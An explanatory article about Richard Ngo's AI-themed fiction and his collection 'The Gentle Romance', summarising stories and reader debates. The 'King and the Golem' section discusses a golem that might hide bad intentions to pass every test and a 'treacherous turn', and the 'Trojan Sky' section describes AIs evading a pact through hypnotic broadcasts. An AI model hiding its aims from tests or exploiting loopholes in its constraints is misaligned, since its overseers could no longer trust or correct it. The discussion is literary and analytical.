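# Narrative Ark: Richard Ngo's Short Fiction about AI Futures

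## What Narrative Ark is and how it led to a book

Narrative Ark is a Substack newsletter where Richard Ngo has posted short stories about possible futures since mid-2023. Ngo is a researcher in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Some of the stories are set a few years from now, in a recognisable world. Others follow minds that split and merge, or a machine travelling through a distant galaxy. In December 2025, Encour Press published revised versions of the best stories, along with three new ones, as *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*.

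The newsletter is free and irregular. In May 2026, its entry in Reletter, a directory of newsletters, listed the tagline "Stories of the future" and 26 issues in three years. That is about one every six weeks, although the entry describes the newsletter as weekly. The 26 issues include a set of poems and the announcement of the book, so there are fewer stories than issues. Ngo also posts the stories on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, where he has gathered many of them into a sequence called *Stories*.

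Ngo came to fiction from working at AI companies. He told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that he grew up between New Zealand and Vietnam and was reading LessWrong in high school. He studied computer science and philosophy at Oxford and took a master's degree in machine learning at Cambridge. He then worked as a research engineer at DeepMind in London until about 2020, partly on early forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its behaviour. He left for a PhD at Cambridge in the philosophy of machine learning, which by his account was barely a field, and stayed a year. He wanted to know what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can do, and what the arguments for existential risk from it rest on. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI,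 then contacted him over Facebook, and Ngo became the company's in-house futurist, with few fixed duties and regular meetings with Altman. He later resigned, in significant part because he had come to distrust the company's leadership, and has since worked independently. According to *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he nearly joined the research organisation Resolution in 2026. It offered him a post on the theory of agents, then withdrew it after he had signed, out of concern that his publicly expressed political opinions would make other researchers harder to hire. Ngo thinks the decision was wrong, but he credits Resolution for making the offer when it already had some sense that he was controversial.

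### Why fiction, and what kinds

Ngo says in *Stories* that he writes fiction because it "forces concreteness" about the future and about how people or AIs would experience it.

The interview with Hsu helps explain why someone in Ngo's line of work would want that. People who argue about AI risk often trade estimates of "P(doom)", the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Ngo told Hsu that this quantity is ill-defined, as are dates for the arrival of AGI. Someone in 1500 trying to forecast the Industrial Revolution would not have known which milestones to look for, because nobody then knew what an industrial revolution was. Defining doom as everybody dying is still ambiguous, because people disagree about whether uploading, a possible future in which a person's mind is moved from the brain to a computer, counts as death. Ngo suggested that it would be better to ask about "P(normal)",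 the chance that the next few decades bring less change than the last century did. He expects a very strange world, which could turn out well or badly, and he finds it hard to put a number on either outcome.

Such terms are harder to leave open in a story than in an argument, because a writer who puts an uploaded man on the page has to decide what he remembers, who still visits him and whether he thinks he has died. Hsu doubted that anyone could list all the plots in which a strong AI emerges and attach sensible probabilities to them. The fiction doesn't try to, and instead works out one plot at a time. As is familiar from the study of forecasting, every detail added to a scenario makes it more vivid but less probable. The stories are therefore better evidence of what a given future might be like to live in than of whether it will come.

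Ngo sorts the stories into three kinds and recommends a starting point in each. The traditional short stories deal mostly with the human side of the future, and he suggests starting with *The Witness*, about a man who wakes up in the future again and again. The vignettes and fables explore an idea more directly, and there he recommends starting with *The Ants and the Grasshopper*, which takes its title from Aesop. He calls the last kind "AI autofiction". Autofiction ordinarily means a novel based on the author's own life, but these stories are based on the imagined life of a future AI and show how the world might look to it. He warns that they tend to assume more technical knowledge, and suggests reading *Succession* first, which follows a probe colonising a distant galaxy.

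The LessWrong sequence opens with *The Ants and the Grasshopper* and continues with shorter or less discussed pieces: *The Ones Who Endure*, *Man in the Arena*, *Fixed Point* (subtitled "a love story"), *Drawn Out*, *Jacob on the Precipice*, *The Witching Hour*, *One*, *The Gods of Straight Lines*, *Eight Magic Lamps* and *The Soul Key*. *The King and the Golem*, a fable, comes midway through them. A later piece is titled ∀, the logical symbol for "for all".

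Several further works show how far the range extends:

- *Tinker* is about a near-future AI that develops computer chips out of proteins and carbon nanotubes.
- *Epistemic status: poetry* heads a set of poems. It plays on the labels that LessWrong writers put at the top of a post to tell readers how sure they are of it.
- *From the Archives* begins with lines from the Epic of Gilgamesh, in which the wild man Enkidu hears an invitation to leave the beasts and come to the city of Uruk.
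- *The Gentle Romance*, which first came out with Asimov Press, follows one man's life through the transition to a utopia. Ngo has put more time and effort into it than into any other story.
- *Trojan Sky*, from March 2025, is a horror story whose narrator has had to recite rules for staying alive every morning since learning to speak.

### The book and its readers

Ngo (2025) announced the collection in *Book Announcement* on 10 November 2025. It contains 22 stories, most of them revised from versions published online. The three new ones are *Lentando*, whose heroine works through copies of herself that will soon be deleted, *The Biggest Short*, about two traders in reputations, and *Kuhn's Ladder*, about a simulated utopia with unexplained glitches. Ngo described the stories' common theme as "the struggle to hold onto our identities" while technology changes radically. He thanked Jessy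 Wu and Marlene Baquiran of Encour Press for making the book much better than it would have been without them. The 224-page book came out on 12 December 2025.

The book came with two endorsements, which NetGalley's *The Gentle Romance* (2025) reproduces. John Schulman, whom the jacket calls the creator of ChatGPT, found the stories "engaging and grounded in real ideas about the future". Hannu Rajaniemi, the novelist who wrote *The Quantum Thief*, said that real AI systems have made countless science-fiction clichés obsolete, and that new stories need a writer with direct experience of such systems. Jacket endorsements are advertising, and Schulman co-founded the company that employed Ngo as its futurist. Rajaniemi does at least offer an argument, which independent readers have repeated.

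The most prominent favourable review is *Rewarding sci-fi book*, a short item by Kevin Kelly in the recommendations newsletter Recomendo. The collection reminded Kelly of anthologies from science fiction's golden age. Kelly praised its technically plausible scenarios, "played out many levels deep", and found more insights per page than in any other book for a long while.

*The Gentle Romance Book Review*, on the Substack Simply Thought, is more detailed and gives the book four stars out of five. The reviewer, who received a free early copy, liked *Tinker* and *Succession* best because their engineering is realistic and the numbers add up, though the review does not rework any of the calculations. It compares Ngo to Arthur C. Clarke for his realism and lack of humour, and recommends the book to people outside AI as a guide to the world that people in the field expect. The reviewer already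 believed much of this, and treats it as obvious that minds will fork and merge millions of times over and that most experience will take place in simulation. The review praises Ngo for putting into narrative what the reviewer had struggled to put into words.

Deane Barker gave up on the book after reading about three quarters of it. In a review also called *The Gentle Romance*, Barker reports having trusted Kelly's recommendation but understood perhaps one story, in which a worker abuses his AI agents. Barker complains that Ngo tells readers as little as possible and leaves them to work out the rest, opening stories in the middle of the action and ending them vaguely. The review is more rueful than hostile, and Barker allows that the fault may lie with the reader. Barker's experience still counts against the idea that the book will explain the AI world to outsiders, since a reader who cannot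 reconstruct a story's setting will not learn much about the future from it.

Some people who liked the book made milder versions of the same complaint. The Simply Thought reviewer found *From the Archives*, which opens the collection, confusing and too long, and *Trojan Sky* slow. On the Goodreads page for *The Gentle Romance* (2025), a reader named Meghan enjoyed the stories of machines taking control but was disconcerted by the parables, particularly *Jacob on the Precipice* and *The King and the Golem*. Another Goodreads reader, Ahmed, felt that some stories stop just as they become interesting, as if the author "trusts the concept more than the characters". By contrast, one reader was gripped by the first story and had to put the book down after every two or three stories to think. Ngo's habit of withholding explanation seems to divide his readers more than any particular idea about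 AI does.

Sofia, who enjoyed the book and recommends it, has a different objection. She thinks it captures the current mood of the AI and rationalist crowd, with its dream of filling the universe with digital minds, and challenges that dream somewhat, but she wished it "pushed back on it harder". Esben, who admired the stories' realism, also called their outlook very optimistic. Both comments suggest that the book is most persuasive to readers who share many of its premises, as the Simply Thought reviewer clearly does.

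By May 2026, *The Gentle Romance* (2025) had 51 ratings on Goodreads, 41 of them four or five stars. Five of the sixteen written comments came from readers who had received free advance copies, though one of them, Meghan, gave the book only 3.75 stars. Two more came from people who had not yet read it. The ratings and comments are few and come from people who sought out a small-press collection by an AI researcher, so they cannot show how a wider audience would respond.

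### The Substack since the book

The November 2025 announcement was Ngo's first post on Narrative Ark in eight months. In it, he said he was still working on a few stories, including his most ambitious so far, and would post them all on the Substack when they were finished. He was unsure how much he would write over the next few years. He suspected that static text would soon stop being the best way to tell stories, and he wanted to work out what should replace the short story.

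Six months later, none of the promised stories had appeared on the site. In May 2026, the newest issue listed by Reletter was still the book announcement, and the latest story was *Trojan Sky*, by then more than a year old. But Ngo was posting on LessWrong during 2026 about Resolution and about politics, and he said there that he was working on a much longer essay about why the alignment community keeps failing to achieve its goals.

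## Stories about power and trust between humans and AI

Ngo deals with trust most directly in *The King and the Golem*, a 2023 fable about a king who has everything he wants except someone to rely on. Anyone near him might be scheming for his throne, so he promises great riches to whoever brings him the most trustworthy thing in the kingdom.

Six people try, and the king finds a flaw in each offering. A teacher brings a book of lessons, but the king's scholars find errors in it. A farmer brings a plow that works perfectly on his own land but sinks too deep in the richer soil near the palace. A merchant presents a dying beggar who has nothing to gain by betraying the man who feeds him. The king offers the beggar revenge on the people who wronged him if he denounces the merchant, and the beggar quickly accepts. A mother presents a daughter she has raised, with firm discipline, to do only good,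 but after a month without discipline the girl is as wild as anyone in the palace. An economist has tables of dependable trends, but he could explain a break in them only after it had happened, and he leaves court rather than bet on the next one. Finally, a philosopher hands over a mirror, because by the king's standards only the king is trustworthy. The king orders him whipped. When the philosopher objects, the king asks why the only trustworthy person in the land should listen to someone less trustworthy, and the philosopher begs to recant.

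### The golem that passes every test

The king cannot find anything he can trust, so he decides to build it. Craftsmen make a golem, and scholars write all their knowledge on the scroll that animates it. For a year, the king and many others watch it follow instructions and record every mistake so someone can fix it, until months go by without a detected error. The king is right to remain unsure, because his method removes only the mistakes that people notice. A golem with no bad intentions and one that had learned to hide them would both finish the year with a clean record.

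The king then tries other tests. He offers the golem freedom, fame and fortune, and it refuses them all. This is some evidence that it doesn't want those things now, but little evidence that it isn't waiting to take the whole kingdom. Next he lets it act however it wishes in the palace. The servants report that it behaves well, but a golem clever enough to plot could also guess that they would report on it. Finally, he sends it across the city to work in every kind of role, and its diligence makes the kingdom rich. This is the best of the tests because it addresses the farmer's problem of a tool that works only in familiar soil, but none of the jobs gave the golem a realistic chance to overthrow him.

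Meanwhile, scribes keep shrinking the writing in the golem's head to fit in more knowledge. It begins to help scholars with their work and officers with enforcing the law, and one day the king realises it has become wiser than he is. He summons it to his garden and admits he could no longer notice or stop a plot. Can he trust it enough to keep it as the right hand of the crown?

The golem answers that its makers designed and raised it to be trustworthy, and that none of its mistakes came from malice. The king replies that scheming courtiers appear trustworthy too. The golem then proposes that he order it to set fire to the building while it stands inside. The king objects that he would hate to lose it, and that it might be counting on a last-minute reprieve. The golem concedes that an untrustworthy golem could use that trick, and says only that the instructions in its head compel it otherwise.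 Reading those instructions would settle the question, but they took many men many years to write, and no scribe can check them. Letting the fire burn would prove the golem's loyalty, but it would also destroy the golem. The king concludes that it will be "a leap of faith, after all" and takes off his crown. They stay there in silence until the light goes.

One reader complained that Ngo ends the story just before a possible "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI that behaved well while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop doing so. Another replied that this was the point, since people today have to decide about AI without knowing whether such a turn will come. The reply seems right, because an ending that showed whether the AI turned would have given readers evidence that the king cannot get.

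Other readers looked for a test that he had missed. One suggested building more golems and putting them in situations where they must sacrifice themselves to save others, until the results gave statistical confidence. The reply was that a golem that foresaw this plan would expect its copies to sacrifice themselves until the king felt safe. The first reader pointed out that this works only if the copies share a goal, and the king might be able to build golems that don't. Another commenter thought that even a perfect simulation of the golem's response to the fire might fail, because the golem might follow updateless decision theory, on which an agent acts on the policy it would have chosen in advance, whatever it has since learned about its situation. Such a golem would burn in the simulation if doing so earned trust outside it. These replies all assume an extraordinarily disciplined schemer,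 and the extra golems would be well worth building to test a clumsier one.

Another objection is that the problem is the king's own judgment. One reader argued that if he can already tell who is trustworthy, the competition is pointless, and if he can't, he has no way to judge it. Another reader suggested that the king is trying to make up for his poor discernment, which even a perfect golem wouldn't fix. The first argument goes too far, because the king's tests do expose the failures of the book, the plow and the beggar, even if they can't confirm a success. The second is harder to dismiss. The philosopher's mirror raised much the same problem, and the king responded by threatening the philosopher.

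The longest objection was that people hold AI to a standard no human meets. Humans lie, don't know their own motives and resist anyone who tries to imprison or kill them, yet societies rely on them. A commenter answered that societies do hold their most powerful systems, such as courts and governments, to high standards, including a lot of internal transparency, so the right standard for AIs depends on whether they are more like those systems or like ordinary people. The objector responded that judges cannot see their own biases either, and cited findings that hungry judges convict more often. Someone else noted that many such findings had not held up. The golem is a poor case for leniency because nobody can stop it by the end of the story, whereas many people could stop an ordinary subject who turned out to be a traitor.

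The fable won the first prize of $1,500 in the AI Fables Writing Contest, which drew 33 to 40 submissions (depending on how they are counted) in about two months. The organisers admired how it shows the difficulty of justifying or verifying trust, and thought it also suggested, less directly, that trusting nothing has consequences too. Second prize went to Alexander Wales's *The Oracle and the Agent*, in which people defer to decisions better than their own and small errors add up to a calamity.

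Rational Animations released an animated version, *The King and the Golem*, on YouTube on 8 November 2024. It cuts little from Ngo's text besides some dialogue tags. Several people on LessWrong praised the animation. Another thought that many of Ngo's stories would make good videos, but found this one nice but "more like a lecture than a video". That may be because most of the script consists of people offering reasons and a king rejecting them.

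### A boy who cannot trust himself

Unlike the king, who knows which of the two figures in the garden he has to doubt, the boy in *Trojan Sky* doesn't know whom to doubt. Ngo tells the story in the second person, addressing the boy, who lives in a village surrounded by desert. The villagers live by a long list of rules. They must not talk to jabberjays or look at screensnakes, whose skins flicker with hypnotic patterns. They must run from glitchers, people whose minds such patterns have overwritten. Above all, they must never look at the night sky.

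When the boy is eight, the village leader, Chief, shows him a glitcher he has staked outside the wall as bait for animals. One of its arms breaks free and its fingers start to trace patterns. The boy stares until his mother pulls him away. Chief tells the boy that a few more seconds would have hypnotised him, and a minute under hypnosis would have given him even odds of becoming a glitcher.

At thirteen, the boy walks into his room and looks at a screensnake's skin. To him, only a few seconds seem to pass before Chief kills the snake. Chief thinks it was five or ten minutes, longer than anyone has ever survived. But the boy can talk, which no glitcher can, and he feels fine, so he concludes that he is immune. Chief will not risk the village on the boy being right. He sends him north to look for another village, whose leader, according to rumour, can also resist.

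The boy finds it after about two weeks. Its leader, Shaman, has guards tie him down for a night in a room full of moaning glitchers. In the morning he is unharmed, the first person ever to pass the test. Shaman tells him that the broken sky was not an accident. He believes humans were once powerful enough to strike a bargain with a vastly stronger enemy, which has been getting around the terms ever since. Shaman has studied glitchers for a decade, hoping to find a cure or spread immunity, and he wants an assistant who is safe around them.

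The boy spends months on the work and begins to live for it. Shaman hurts the glitchers when they fail to dress themselves or speak. The boy copies their gestures and trains them to follow his commands. He has days of fugue, after which his notes are "eerily insightful". Once he sleepwalks into the glitchers' room and wakes to find every head turned towards him. The two researchers work out how the glitchers' sounds match their gestures, and Shaman asks whether the boy could learn to speak as they do.

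The boy then comes to in the laboratory, with Shaman shaking him. Shaman is terrified. He says that immunity doesn't exist, and that the two of them are a subtler kind of glitcher, able to pass among people and clever enough to research how to make more. He begs the boy to destroy the work and kill him. A moment later Shaman's face goes blank, and he smiles and tells the boy he must have had a bad dream. The smile convinces the boy, who kills him, leaves a note telling the villagers to kill the captive glitchers, and carries the papers into the desert to burn. As he watches the flames, he begins to doubt that Shaman said any of it, but he stabs himself anyway. Dying, he realises that the rules no longer apply to him, so he rolls onto his back and looks up at the stars. They whirl, he thinks how beautiful they are, and his mind falls into the spiral.

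The boy thought he was immune because he could speak and think clearly and felt like himself, but a subtle infection would leave all of that intact. The night among the glitchers could detect only a crude infection, so it had the same weakness as the king's year of watching. Shaman and the boy are also sincere, which makes them worse than liars, because their wish to save humanity keeps them working for the enemy. Chief's refusal to make an exception for a boy he likes is the only defence that even partly succeeds. It saves his village, but the boy walks on to the place where he can do the most damage.

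### The pact behind the story, and whether an image could do this

In the story, only Shaman describes the bargain, and he is himself compromised. Ngo filled in more in the comments, where a reader had proposed a backstory. On this reading, the enemy is a civilisation of AIs, bound by a pact to leave the Earth unmodified and not to communicate with or manipulate its unenhanced humans. The "stars" are satellites in low orbit that watch the ground and beam hypnotic images at people. The pact allows this because the broadcasts are one-way and come from outside the Earth. The AIs get almost no feedback, so most of their attacks only partly work and leave shambling glitchers. To get around this problem, the AIs create the subtle glitchers. They plant only a fascination with glitchers in the victim, who uses their own intelligence to work out what the failed programs were supposed to be and finally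 runs them.

Ngo replied that this was "almost exactly how I intended it" but made two corrections. Satellites that aimed at individuals would come too close to communicating with them, so he had imagined a network forming a single screen across the sky, playing a video that infects any unenhanced human who looks. The humans who negotiated the pact had made sure that sunlight would still reach the Earth, but they had not thought to forbid satellites that people could see. He also said the attacks are crude because overwriting a mind through a brief visual stimulus is hard, not because the AIs lack data, since they could create humans to experiment on. He then realized that a captured person could stare at the sky for as long as it took to reprogram them properly, so the ordinary glitchers are perhaps "unrealistically incompetent". The reader suggested that they are a permanently failed attack,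 like a buggy computer worm that has locked out its own creators. Ngo had no explanation for the hostile animals or the desert.

The gap in the pact resembles a familiar worry in AI alignment, that a system will follow the wording of an instruction but defeat its purpose. But the AIs in this story are parties to an agreement and were never trying to please anyone, and they have centuries to look for anything the other side forgot to prohibit.

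Readers also argued over whether any image could take over a brain. The idea draws on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that an artificial neural network misreads them. The idea's main defender argued that the eyes send the brain about eight megabits a second, by one estimate, while a person's choices amount to something like ten bits a second, which leaves a great deal of room for influence. Advertising and cults already shift behaviour through the senses, the defender added, so a powerful enough optimiser could probably find images that push neurons into a new, self-sustaining pattern. The optimiser would need only a pattern that crashes one brain and goes on to crash others, rather than full control of the victim.

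The best reply was that vision affects behaviour mostly through judgements, such as that something looks like a snake or a friend, and these carry far less information than the image does, so raw capacity is the wrong measure. An advertisement affects people much as seeing its contents in real life would. Nobody has found a human adversarial example of the story's kind, and one that worked on one person might well fail on another, or from a different angle. Cults are a weak precedent, because a cult can respond to its recruits and control much of what they see and hear over a long period. Another reader added that a cult member, unlike a glitcher, still acts like a human being with unusual priorities.

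On present evidence the sceptics have the better case, and the defender admitted to offering hunches more than deductions. But the lack of known examples supports the sceptics less than it appears to, because researchers usually find adversarial images by running a network repeatedly and adjusting the picture each time, which nobody can do with a living brain. One commenter pointed out that somebody would certainly try it on uploaded minds, and Ngo's AIs can already be run this way. The same commenter mentioned flashing lights, which can disrupt a brain by setting off epileptic seizures, though a seizure is much simpler than a research programme.

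### What the strong owe the weak

The grasshopper in *The Ants and the Grasshopper*, which Ngo posted in June 2023, comes to the ants with nothing, unlike the humans of *Trojan Sky*, who once had enough power to demand a pact. The story has 463 points in *Parables & Fables*, LessWrong's index of such pieces, about a hundred more than the next parable on the list. It begins with a short version of Aesop's fable, in which a starving grasshopper asks the ants for food in winter and admits to having sung and danced all summer, and the ants turn away in disgust. Ngo then retells the fable repeatedly, often picking up an earlier version partway through and changing how it ends. Søren Kierkegaard, whom Ngo names among his inspirations, did something similar with the story of Abraham and Isaac at the start of *Fear and Trembling*.

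The early retellings give the ants better and better reasons for refusing to feed the grasshopper. In one they are sympathetic but worry that charity would set up the wrong incentives, and they go back to work a little proud of being too clever to help. In another the grasshopper did store food but lost it in a flood. The ants feed it, and hundreds of others hear about this and arrive with tragic stories, many of them false. The ants set up a system to vet claims, fraud adds to the paperwork, and other creatures pool their food in large storehouses that can handle the paperwork. Several storehouses fail, the ants respond with regulations and taxes, and eventually they produce no food at all and some of them become petty tyrants. This whole history turns out to be an argument the ants are making to the grasshopper. They conclude that they cannot give it any food because they must limit their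 own power, and they return to work quietly satisfied with such defensible reasons for keeping everything.

The argument has some merit, and each step in it has happened somewhere. Ngo seems to be criticizing how comfortable it makes the ants. In the next variation, one of them brushes past the grasshopper and whispers an offer to bring food at dusk: "We can preserve the law and still forgive the deviation." Ngo had moved this line to an earlier place in the piece. A reader objected that it had been the climax of the bureaucracy sequence, because it showed that a person inside a grotesque system can still do a kind thing when they know enough about the particular case. After thinking about it on and off for several years, Ngo agreed and moved it back. The reader was right about the placement, since the line now answers the ants' best argument instead of a weaker one. The answer is still limited,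 because the law would soon disappear if every ant secretly fed a grasshopper.

The next two versions replace pity with fear. In the first, the rejected grasshopper huddles with others of its kind, they turn into locusts, and the swarm destroys the ants, which seems to give ants a reason to be generous. In the second, the ants know about locusts, so they kill the grasshopper on sight and feed it to their queen. Anyone who defends charity as protection against the poor has to explain why killing them wouldn't be easier.

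The ants then become the builders of great cities, who have outcompeted every lone hero, and later machines spreading between galaxies. By then the grasshopper is the last remnant of the humans who chose individual freedom and spent their resources on laughter and love. Readers who agreed with the ants about incentives now see their own species asking for food. The ants reply that helping would go against their nature. They must keep expanding, though they do not yet know what all the resources will be for.

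After a false start in technical jargon, which Ngo breaks off with "No, that's not it", the last grasshopper offers a trade instead of pleading. It relies on timeless decision theory, under which agents who reason in similar ways can keep bargains even when nothing enforces them. The grasshopper cooperates so that the ants can harvest its reserves fractionally faster. In return, after stripping its mind for useful shortcuts, they store what remains, compressed and "waiting for summer", until the expansion ends and they can run it again in a tiny part of a computer made of stars. This is the only version in which the ants as a whole agree to give the grasshopper a future, and they agree because it still has something to offer them. But the grasshopper, as the weaker party, has to do its part first and wait aeons for the ants to do theirs, and it is no more able than the king was to check the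 promise.

Humans have power over AIs today, and *Notes from a Prompt Factory* shows one man using it. The narrator spends his days shouting at dozens or hundreds of AIs to make them work faster, and he sends slow ones to a "punishment wall" where the others can hear them. His opening confession that he is a spiteful man echoes Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. When an AI called 457 asks whether he is all right and suggests that he might do better with more friends, he sends it to the wall with no end time. His colleagues confront him, and one points out that his results are below average although he punishes far more than anyone else. The supervisor tells him to treat his AIs better and then leaves him alone, partly because the narrator knows the firm's biggest customer. Months later 457 is still at the wall, and he gives it small respites to keep it coherent enough to go on suffering.

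Several readers found the story horrifying, and Ngo added a content warning after one regretted reading it. Another reader worried that absolute power over AIs could bring out cruelty in people even if the AIs only appeared to suffer. The office in the story does little to prevent such cruelty. Its constant measurements of output show that the punishment doesn't work, but nobody with the authority to stop the narrator thinks 457 is worth a quarrel with a customer.

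## Stories about identity when minds are copied, merged or replaced

The unnamed, lonely programmer in *The Gentle Romance* owns augmented reality glasses but leaves their AI assistant switched off for months. He shudders at the thought of something watching and judging him all day, the way people do. He then goes through a dozen or so changes, none of which anyone forces on him. By the end of the story he has shared his mind with others for decades, first with his wife and then with a hivemind, a group of minds linked so closely that they think as one.

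### One step at a time

He turns the assistant on only because every app on the glasses has its own AI and he is tired of dealing with them all. The assistant knows everything the glasses have ever recorded, so it understands him at once, and talking to people soon feels like a strain by comparison. They argue only about the future. He thinks many people with good salaries and good healthcare are just killing time until they die. The assistant expects humans to leave their bodies for virtual worlds, and he bets that these posthumans will be disgusted by how primitive people once were. The assistant disagrees and tells him, "You'll look back and love your current self." When he asks how it could know, it tells him to wait and see.

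He takes the next step out of envy. A college friend he has always liked answers every joke faster than he can, because her assistant sends her abstract images instead of text. He worries that the images could carry subliminal messages, but he tries them when he gets home. A month later he rarely reads text. The images also remind him of his last few conversations with each friend, and he becomes confident enough to go for drinks with his colleagues and join a book club.

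At work he now takes in more than he has time to think about, so he finds a service that predicts what he would conclude after longer reflection. Each time he solves a problem, it asks him what summary would have helped an earlier version of himself, and it learns from his answers. The predictions come in his own voice, which he finds arrogant, and it calls him an idiot as often as he calls himself one. After he records only gentle messages for a few days, the voice becomes gentler, which makes it easier for him to be gentle too. He calls it his meta-self and sends it to meetings with other people's meta-selves.

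Then he buys a scanner that reads thoughts by ultrasound. His meta-self can now pick up feelings at the edge of his awareness, and it gives separate voices to his wishes to be respected, to be good and to be desired. (In his nonfiction, Ngo calls such parts of a mind subagents.) The man finds more shame than he expected, and some anger, and the meta-self coaches him in talking to both. He starts organising events for his friends. He meets Elena at one of them, and his meta-self prompts him to ask her out. After their first date, he uses the scanner to trace his fear of rejection to particular memories, and decides he is more resilient now than he was then.

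A later headset records individual neurons, which lets him run copies of parts of his mind in the cloud. He wonders whether the copies fear being shut down. He would feel better if he could keep their memories, but that requires a surgical implant, which he gets after weeks of deliberation. Afterwards he lives several streams of experience at once and watches his own wedding from a thousand angles. Over the next decade his biological brain becomes the slowest part of him. He and Elena lie down in a hospital, holding hands, and he barely notices the change as their bodies "drift into a final sleep".

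Ngo calls him "he" until the couple hold a second wedding some months later, where they join their memories and thoughts until nothing separates them. From the next sentence, Ngo writes "ze" and "zir". Ze remembers two childhoods. Ze has three children, each made by merging infant versions of the two original minds in a different way, and they soon spend most of their time in environments too alien for zir to follow. Ze then looks for old friends, some of whom have formed a hivemind. Ze hesitates to join because part of zir has always wanted to be exceptional, but decides that the point of being exceptional was to find somewhere to belong.

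When the hivemind cannot agree on whether to colonise other stars, it splits up for a while so that each original member can choose alone, and the story's pronoun goes back to "he". Alone in his own mind for the first time in decades, he wonders how he ever stood it. He decides at once to go, sure that Elena will as well. Then he thinks of the cynical young man he used to be and tells him "I love you". The story breaks off in the middle of his next thought.

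The early steps are more convincing, partly because Ngo worked so hard on them. A friend marked about fifty vague passages in a draft with the comment "like what?", and Ngo took about a year to deal with most of them. The later steps are much larger, and Ngo tells them faster. The man could have stopped wearing the glasses at any time, but he could not have gone back to his body after the hospital. His merger with Elena takes only a few sentences, in a feedback loop of love that "overwhelms them".

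Ngo credits three influences. Richard Schwartz is presumably the psychotherapist who developed Internal Family Systems, a therapy in which patients talk to the conflicting parts of themselves, much as the man does with his scanner. Nick Cammarata is an AI researcher who studies how neural networks work internally and has also written about meditation. The plot owes most to Marc Stiegler's 1989 story "The Gentle Seduction", the title story of a 1990 collection. In Alban Leveau-Vallier's (2016) summary, a woman meets headbands, nanobots, rejuvenation and immortality one by one. Each worries her until she tries it: "And then, it just didn't seem to matter". One reader thought the two stories' titles should be swapped, because Stiegler's heroine receives her technology from a man who loves her, while Ngo's couple are seduced by algorithms.

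### Whether a changed mind's approval counts

The assistant's prediction has the same problem as Stiegler's refrain. A worry can stop mattering because it was mistaken or because the change removed the part of the person that worried, and both would feel the same to the person afterwards.

The prediction is also narrower than it seems. The man had bet that posthumans would find their ancestors disgusting, and he loses the bet. But people can feel tenderly towards their younger selves and still think they made terrible decisions. The ending endorses the changes only because he also finds his old solitude unbearable and is eager to grow further.

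Philosophers call changes like his transformative experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines them as changes that teach people what something is like, when they could not have learned it any other way, and that also alter their core preferences and goals. L. A. Paul (2014), in *The Transformative Experience*, gives the example of a single chance to become a vampire, when all your friends and relatives have already done it and tell you that it is the best thing ever. Paul (2019) asks how good such evidence is when the change is irreversible and you cannot know what being a vampire is like until you are one. According to the summary of an interview with Paul on Preposterous Universe, the physicist Sean Carroll's site, asking people who have made any such change doesn't show whether it would be good by the standards of someone who hasn't.

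Elizabeth Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, is more trusting. She thinks that people can imagine what parenthood would be like, and that even if they couldn't, a woman could still decide rationally by relying on what others tell her about it. That seems right for ordinary life, where refusing all testimony from changed people would mean ignoring everyone older. But Harman also discusses the objection that parents, who are glad their children exist, may take this as a sign that having them was the better choice, although it can be reasonable to be glad of a child either way. Her earlier paper, *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), names this way of thinking in its title. It closely fits Ngo's hero, who can hardly regret the scanner or the implant without regretting the life with Elena that grew out of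 them. He would probably be glad even if another life would have been better.

His approval would count for more if he could have withheld it, and there is some evidence that he could. He hesitates over the implant and again over the hivemind, he remembers his old life in detail, and the hivemind lets him go before he makes his last choice. He can also be compared with the billions of people who kept their bodies or stayed separate. One LessWrong reader who defended the story stressed that the characters get to reflect before each step, under only mild pressure to keep up with their neighbours. But the same reader expected real versions of these tools to hollow people out by default without anyone noticing, and a man hollowed out in this way might also look back and think "I love you".

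A reader commenting on Asimov Press said Ngo's story was about an AI, not a human, and objected to the comparison with the ship of Theseus, whose planks are replaced one at a time. If someone builds a house from the planks, the reader argued, it is no longer a ship. Another reader was reminded of Scott Alexander's story *The Whispering Earring*, in which an earring gives such good advice that its wearers live splendidly while their brains waste away. The house comparison is a little unfair to Ngo's hero, who still recognises himself and his wife when he leaves the hivemind. But Ngo chose that outcome, and nobody knows whether a real person would come out intact.

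The wishes he had at the beginning are a better guide to how well things go for him than his feelings at the end. He wanted friends, he wanted people to stop judging him, and as a teenager he dreamed of escaping to another galaxy. By those standards the first half of the story goes very well for him, and the people around him could have seen that. After the merger, the standards start to change. Ze reinterprets the wish to be exceptional as a wish to belong just when ze has to give up being exceptional to join the hivemind. That may be real insight, but a person being absorbed would think it anyway.

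Ngo explained his own view in reply to a reader who questioned his image of Elena and the man growing together like the roots of two trees. The reader wrote that trees in real forests strangle each other, and wondered which of the two had "spiritually died". Ngo answered that he is a romantic, in that he thinks people can gain almost without limit from such closeness if they are careful and skilful enough. Few people are today, and he wanted to show AI supplying most of the skill. He thinks trees strangle each other because they are not intelligent enough to cooperate. His answer depends heavily on the AI, but he leaves open two questions from another reader: what keeps the story's AIs on people's side, and where they have gone by the end.

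### A later self who looks back with contempt

In *The Witness* a man also meets the person he will become, and the meeting goes much worse. The narrator is a defence lawyer who signed up on a whim for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. He wakes again and again, as the publisher writes on NetGalley, but always in the same future, about a century after his death.

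The lawyer first wakes feeling restless. A tall man in a dark suit is at the door, with a police badge that gives his name as Travis. The lawyer knows everyone in the local department, so he goes to phone the station, and Travis raises his hand to snap his fingers. The lawyer wakes again, feeling better than he has in decades, and lets Travis in. Travis freezes a book in mid-air, makes the lawyer strong enough to lift a table with one hand, and explains that the lawyer is now a simulation of his own brain. When the lawyer asks whether Travis has altered his mood to make him more trusting, Travis terminates him.

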